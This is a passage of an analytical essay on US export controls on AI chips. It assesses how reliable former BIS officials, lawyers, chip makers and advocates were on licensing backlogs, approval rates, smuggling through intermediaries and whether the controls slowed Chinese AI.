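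Companies themselves asked for some of the detail they complain about. A foundry can apply a 30-billion-transistor limit more consistently than a general instruction to be careful, even though the limit takes pages of definitions to explain. BIS could help honest small companies most by deciding their applications quickly and by exempting chips too weak to matter. Exempting companies because they are small would make it easy for smugglers to evade the controls by using small companies.

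## Which kinds of experience exposed which weaknesses?

Practitioners mostly found weaknesses through their own work. Foundries struggled to catch designers who misstated a chip's performance, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. Wolf (2023), in *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee*, drew on years of running BIS's licensing when he warned that the system was "already beyond full capacity". Practitioners were less reliable about the parts of the process that others handled, and some had reason to play down faults in their own.

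| Group | Dated claim | Later event | What the group missed or played down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing officials | May 2023: Wolf says licensing is beyond capacity | average decision time rose from 38 days in fiscal 2023 to 60 in 2024 | buyers who never apply |
| Enforcement officials | early 2026: Peters says violators use increasingly complex networks | prosecutors announced the New York case in March 2026 | how little big fines reveal about undetected schemes |
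| Trade lawyers | May 2023: Cinelli says companies need a technical expert, an economist and a lawyer to apply the rules | in May 2026 officials argued over what their own policy meant for Chinese subsidiaries | people who understand the rules and lie |
| Chip makers | May 2025: Huang says there is no evidence of chip diversion | Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025 | where chips go after the first sale |
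| Cloud companies | 2024: a trade group says providers cannot know when customers train AI models | BIS based its November 2026 limit on customers' parent companies and computing power | how much their billing records reveal |

### How good were the warnings?

Wolf was right about waiting times, but he expected money to fix them. He wanted Congress to at least double BIS's budget, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023). Some of the delay since 2025 has had other causes. In her office's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove blamed the leadership's "baseless distrust and marginalization of career staff," which a bigger budget would not have prevented.

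Some of the clearest early warnings about resale also came from former BIS officials who were not investigators. In 2023 Wolf asked for joint enforcement with allies, with "particular attention to global distributor and re-seller networks". Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consulting firm, later found that the main chip prosecutions all involved intermediaries and front companies. Matt Borman, another former senior official, said in June 2025 that BIS needed better information about controlled goods leaving third countries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025). About a year and a half later, Malaysia had to ask Washington who was importing Nvidia's chips.

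Peters's claim is less impressive as a prediction because enforcement officials usually know about investigations long before prosecutors announce charges. He may have been describing the New York case when he seemed to be predicting it. His testimony is well informed, but it doesn't show that he can foresee the next scheme.

Cinelli's complaint about complexity has proved well founded. Nikakhtar (2023), who wanted much stricter controls, supported it in *Statement of Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar*, telling the same hearing that only an engineer could reliably work out what the control list covered. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* predicted in early 2026 that BIS would need more resources to monitor the sales it licensed. That forecast, also by lawyers, remains mostly untested because Beijing then held up most of the H200s that BIS had approved.

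Chip makers probably knew better than anyone how companies would redesign products around a limit. They had no commercial reason to explain this to BIS in advance, and their knowledge showed mainly in their products, such as the three chips Nvidia announced a month after the October 2023 rule.

The cloud companies' warning was partly right, because the November 2026 rule's exemption for recommendation systems depends on seeing customers' workloads, though most of the rule does not. The companies also had reason to say little about how much they can learn from customers' bills.

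People without practical experience sometimes saw a problem as early as practitioners did. In February 2024, researchers at the think tank CNAS (2024) urged BIS to group countries by their risk of chip diversion. BIS cited diversion risk in November 2026 when it added Malaysia and four other countries to its license list.

Outsiders can also make mistakes that an exporter would probably catch. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* repeats an estimate that more than a million "intentionally downgraded" Nvidia chips reached China through gray markets. The figure is doubtful because Nvidia sold its downgraded chips to China openly while the rules allowed it.

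### One approval rate, two readings

Wolf and Nikakhtar had both helped run BIS, but they disagreed about the 98 percent license approval rate that members of Congress kept citing at the May 2023 hearing. Nikakhtar repeatedly called the rate "ridiculous", according to WTTL, a trade newsletter. Wolf thought it was to be expected, because exporters seldom apply for licenses they think BIS will refuse.

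The 98 percent depends on what one counts. Nikakhtar gave Congress BIS's figures for 2021, when it processed 41,446 applications. It approved 35,630, denied 707 and returned 5,109 without a decision:

Share of all applications: 35,630 ÷ 41,446 = 86 percent  
Share of those approved or denied: 35,630 ÷ (35,630 + 707) = 98 percent

BIS may return an application because it contains a mistake or because the sale needs no license. But Nikakhtar testified that officers sometimes returned applications to avoid a dispute between departments, and that some applicants then shipped the goods anyway. Outsiders could not have learned this from the totals. If she is right, both percentages are misleading, because some returned applications were refusals in practice and others were closer to approvals.

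Neither percentage is very informative about China. The largest group of approvals in 2021, about one in seven, was for military aircraft and related items, and the United States has banned exports of military goods to China for decades. Steve Coonen, a former Defense Department official who reviewed technology exports to China, gave the hearing a more relevant figure. He said BIS had approved 91 percent of applications for China in 2022, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *Biden's China Bans*.

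Even an approval rate for China alone would not show how strict the policy is, because exporters don't apply for licenses they have no hope of getting. Suppose exporters are considering 100 sales there. Under a strict policy, they rule out 60 as hopeless, apply for 40 licenses, and get 38. Under a lenient policy, they rule out only 20, apply for 80, and get 76. The approval rate is 95 percent in both cases, but the lenient policy allows twice as many sales.

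Wolf's explanation therefore implies that a high approval rate doesn't show whether BIS officials were careful or careless. Two months earlier, BIS (2023) had similarly said that approvals alone were not enough to judge its licensing policy. It was replying to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023), which criticized sales to Chinese companies on the Entity List.

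Wolf's rule of thumb was that a rate below 90 percent means officials have become stricter than the written policy. He did not say how to count returned applications. If they are included, the rate was below 90 percent every year from 2017 to 2021, so by his rule BIS would have been unusually strict throughout.

### What were they really arguing about?

Nikakhtar's main complaint was about policy. She said BIS reviewed applications case by case for 81 percent of the roughly 473 Chinese companies then on the Entity List, which she considered almost equivalent to removing them from it. She wanted BIS to presume denial for all of them, and for sensitive technology going to China generally. Wolf advised people who disliked individual licenses to change the policy behind them, so the two agreed that any change would have to be made in policy.

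Nikakhtar and Wolf disagreed about whether American companies need sales in China to stay ahead. Nikakhtar argued that their earnings there were tiny compared with Chinese subsidies and could not keep the United States ahead. Wolf feared that foreign competitors would take the sales and use the money to overtake American firms. People who run a licensing office learn how officials decide applications, but not how much a company will invent with an extra billion dollars of revenue, or how much military risk a country should accept in return.

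Nikakhtar and Wolf also disagreed about the staff. Nikakhtar told the hearing that BIS needed a "complete culture shift" in licensing. She thought officials there were too friendly to business, while Wolf thought they were overworked. Both could be right, since an officer with too many applications may approve doubtful ones because refusing takes more work. Neither witness offered a way to measure how often this happened.

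Nikakhtar and Wolf both wanted better data. Nikakhtar asked BIS to publish its decisions by item and type of buyer, so that Congress could see what was going to China and to whom. Wolf wanted the Commerce Department to set up an office to study whether controls worked, and said that officials made many decisions on "gut and anecdote and partial data". BIS has since published less data, leaving approval and denial rates out of its report for 2025.

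For AI chips, the whole dispute over license applications overlooked smuggling without a license. Coonen complained that BIS approved applications unless it had specific signs of diversion, and that such evidence was "extremely difficult to obtain". Later smuggling cases support his point about how hard the evidence is to get. But the smugglers in the three main prosecutions never had licenses, so a tougher review of applications would not have stopped them.

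### A good call and a bad one from the same witness

Nikakhtar's testimony shows why a critic's record on one subject is a poor guide to their record on the next. She told the hearing that BIS should treat affiliates of listed companies as listed too, and make exporters responsible for identifying them. BIS did much the same with the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, more than two years after she identified the gap, although it set the ownership threshold at 50 percent and she had suggested treating 25 percent as control.

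At the same hearing she said that "China no longer needs us" and could make leading-edge chips itself. But by May 2026 Nvidia and AMD had sought permission to sell 3.4 million chips to companies with Chinese ties, and other Chinese buyers were renting chips abroad or allegedly paying smugglers. Her claim looks somewhat better now that Chinese chips dominate their home market, but it was wrong when she made it. It also fitted badly with her proposals, because tighter controls would do little harm to a country that needed nothing from the United States.

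Nikakhtar had worked for years on trade law and company ownership, which prepared her well to spot a gap in the Entity List. She had less experience with how hard advanced chips are to make.

### Who pays the critics?

Many former officials now work for firms that advise the companies BIS regulates. Wolf told Congress in 2023 that he was a partner at Akin, that his views were his own and that he was "not advocating for or against any potential changes" on anyone else's behalf. He made the same disclosure a year later in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Wolf 2024). Nikakhtar likewise said at the start of her testimony that she did not speak for her law firm, Wiley, or its clients.

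These disclosures are useful but limited, because neither witness named clients and a listener could not tell which clients were waiting for licenses or facing investigation. Official introductions can leave out more. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Subcommittee Hearing Announcement* (2023) listed Cinelli as a fellow of the National Security Institute but did not mention her law firm, Morgan Lewis.

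It is hard to tell which rules would benefit someone who works for a law firm, because exporters often want looser controls, but strict and complicated ones bring their lawyers more work. Nikakhtar's plan would have required exporters to trace who owned their customers, and many would have paid a firm like hers for help. When BIS issued the November 2026 rule, Wiley published a guide for clients, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

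Supporters of strict controls have commitments too. *U.S. Technologies and the Emboldening of China* describes Coonen, its author, as having resigned from the Defense Department in protest at its handling of technology exports. Giving up a job is good evidence that he believed what he said, though not that he was right. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Completely Failing to Stop Sensitive Tech Exports to China* (2023), he published the report through China Tech Threat, a group that campaigns for stronger controls.

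In a report the following January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) warned that licensing officials "cannot see themselves as the voice of business", which is close to what Coonen had said. WTTL's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform* reports that the committee drew extensively on his work, so a charge made by both Coonen and the committee should not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

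Advocacy groups can be selective without saying anything false. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* puts the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024 at 140,000. That is Grunewald and Fist's median estimate, but the group leaves out their range, which starts at 10,000. The Coalition for a Prosperous America published extracts from the 2023 hearing and concluded that controls were "not really" working. It represents American producers, some of whom compete with Chinese imports.

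Officials have their own records and budgets to defend. The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* is an interview with Estevez, who ran BIS when it introduced the chip limits. BIS (2024) told Congress it needed more funding, as most agencies do. Their evidence still has value, because the people with the most direct knowledge of a rule nearly always have a stake in it.

### Testing two claims about smuggling

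A reader who cannot check the law or the hardware can still ask four questions about a practitioner's claim:

- Is it specific enough to turn out wrong?
- Can an outsider check it?
- Does it go against the speaker's interest?
- Do people with opposed interests agree with it?

The claim that chips reach China through resellers and intermediaries is well supported. Investigators could look for the route it describes, and the guilty pleas in the Texas and New York cases are public. The claim also went somewhat against Wolf's interest, because closer attention to resellers means more questions for the exporters his firm advises. Prosecutors, advocates of stricter controls and now Nvidia's chief executive all accept that it happens. They still disagree about how many chips take this route, so the claim is reliable as a description of the method but not as an estimate of its scale.

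Even before Hsu's guilty plea, there was good reason to discount Huang's statement in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. The statement passes only the first test, since a single smuggled chip would refute it. Outsiders could not check what Nvidia had seen, and the statement helped Nvidia argue against new restrictions. Kessler, whose agents investigate smuggling, called smuggling "just a fact" and feared that the cases BIS caught were "just the tip of the iceberg". *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) also reports that Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over suspected false declarations about server purchases.

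The questions are less reliable when a claim is both self-serving and true. Nvidia had an obvious interest in complaining that BIS kept changing the limits, but its motives hardly matter because anyone can confirm the complaint by reading the rules in order.

Wolf and Hammond both wanted more money for BIS. Hammond, a think tank economist, asked Congress in *BIS and the U.S.-China Competition* to grant the agency's full request of $223.4 million for 2025. Exporters want faster licenses, while supporters of strict controls want more investigations, and a larger budget could pay for either. Wolf and Hammond's agreement is therefore decent evidence that BIS was short of money, but weak evidence about how it should spend a larger budget.

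### Where practical knowledge stops

Practitioners can often say where chips went, or at least the destination listed in the paperwork. They have no special knowledge of how much a chip shortage slows Chinese AI, because that depends on what Chinese developers would have built with more chips.

Suppose a developer gets half the chips it wanted, so the same training run should take about twice as long. If its engineers then halve the calculations needed, the run finishes on the original date. The controls still had an effect, because with the new method and a full supply of chips, the developer could have finished in half the time or trained a larger model. An observer might miss that effect, and a license file contains none of the information needed to see it.

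Witnesses with relevant experience have reached opposite conclusions. In May 2025 one told Congress that the chip controls had so far failed, while others wanted the government to enforce them better, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025). The following month Borman said the controls had slowed China's production of the most advanced chips. His claim is easier to assess, because analysts can take apart a Chinese chip and see how a factory made it. But it isn't directly about AI models, which developers can also train on chips they bought before the controls, rented or smuggled in.

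Chinese developers know more, but they have reasons to exaggerate or conceal. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that DeepSeek's chief executive called chip controls the biggest barrier to Chinese AI progress, and that the company tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips. Both points suggest that the shortage is real, but they don't show how many months of delay it causes. An executive who wants the controls lifted also has a reason to stress the damage.

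Evidence that the controls failed has the same limit. Burnham (2026), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrote that Chinese firms tied to the military had obtained far more computing power than domestic suppliers could have provided. If so, the controls failed badly, but judging the harm would still require knowing what the firms did with the chips.

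Part of the difficulty is that the government has not said what result it wants. In early 2026, IST asked what the "desired end state" of the controls was and how to measure success. Investigators can examine China's factories if the aim is to keep it from making advanced chips, but if the aim is to keep Chinese models behind American ones, they have to compare models and work out how much of any gap comes from hardware. Approving hundreds of thousands of H200s might be compatible with the first aim but work against the second.

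Wolf's definition of success was narrower than either. He called a control "effective" if it limited the flow of a technology to China from any source, which is roughly what licensing and customs records can help measure. A control could meet that standard and still have little effect on Chinese AI if developers found ways to do more with fewer chips.

BIS could not reliably answer even the narrower question. Wolf told Congress in 2023 that the agency lacked the resources to properly evaluate "any of its controls", and a year later he said it lacked the resources to evaluate "most" of them. The evaluation office he proposed could track shipments and study substitutes. It would also need people who train large models professionally, and intelligence about what Chinese laboratories had planned to build, to estimate the effect on Chinese AI.
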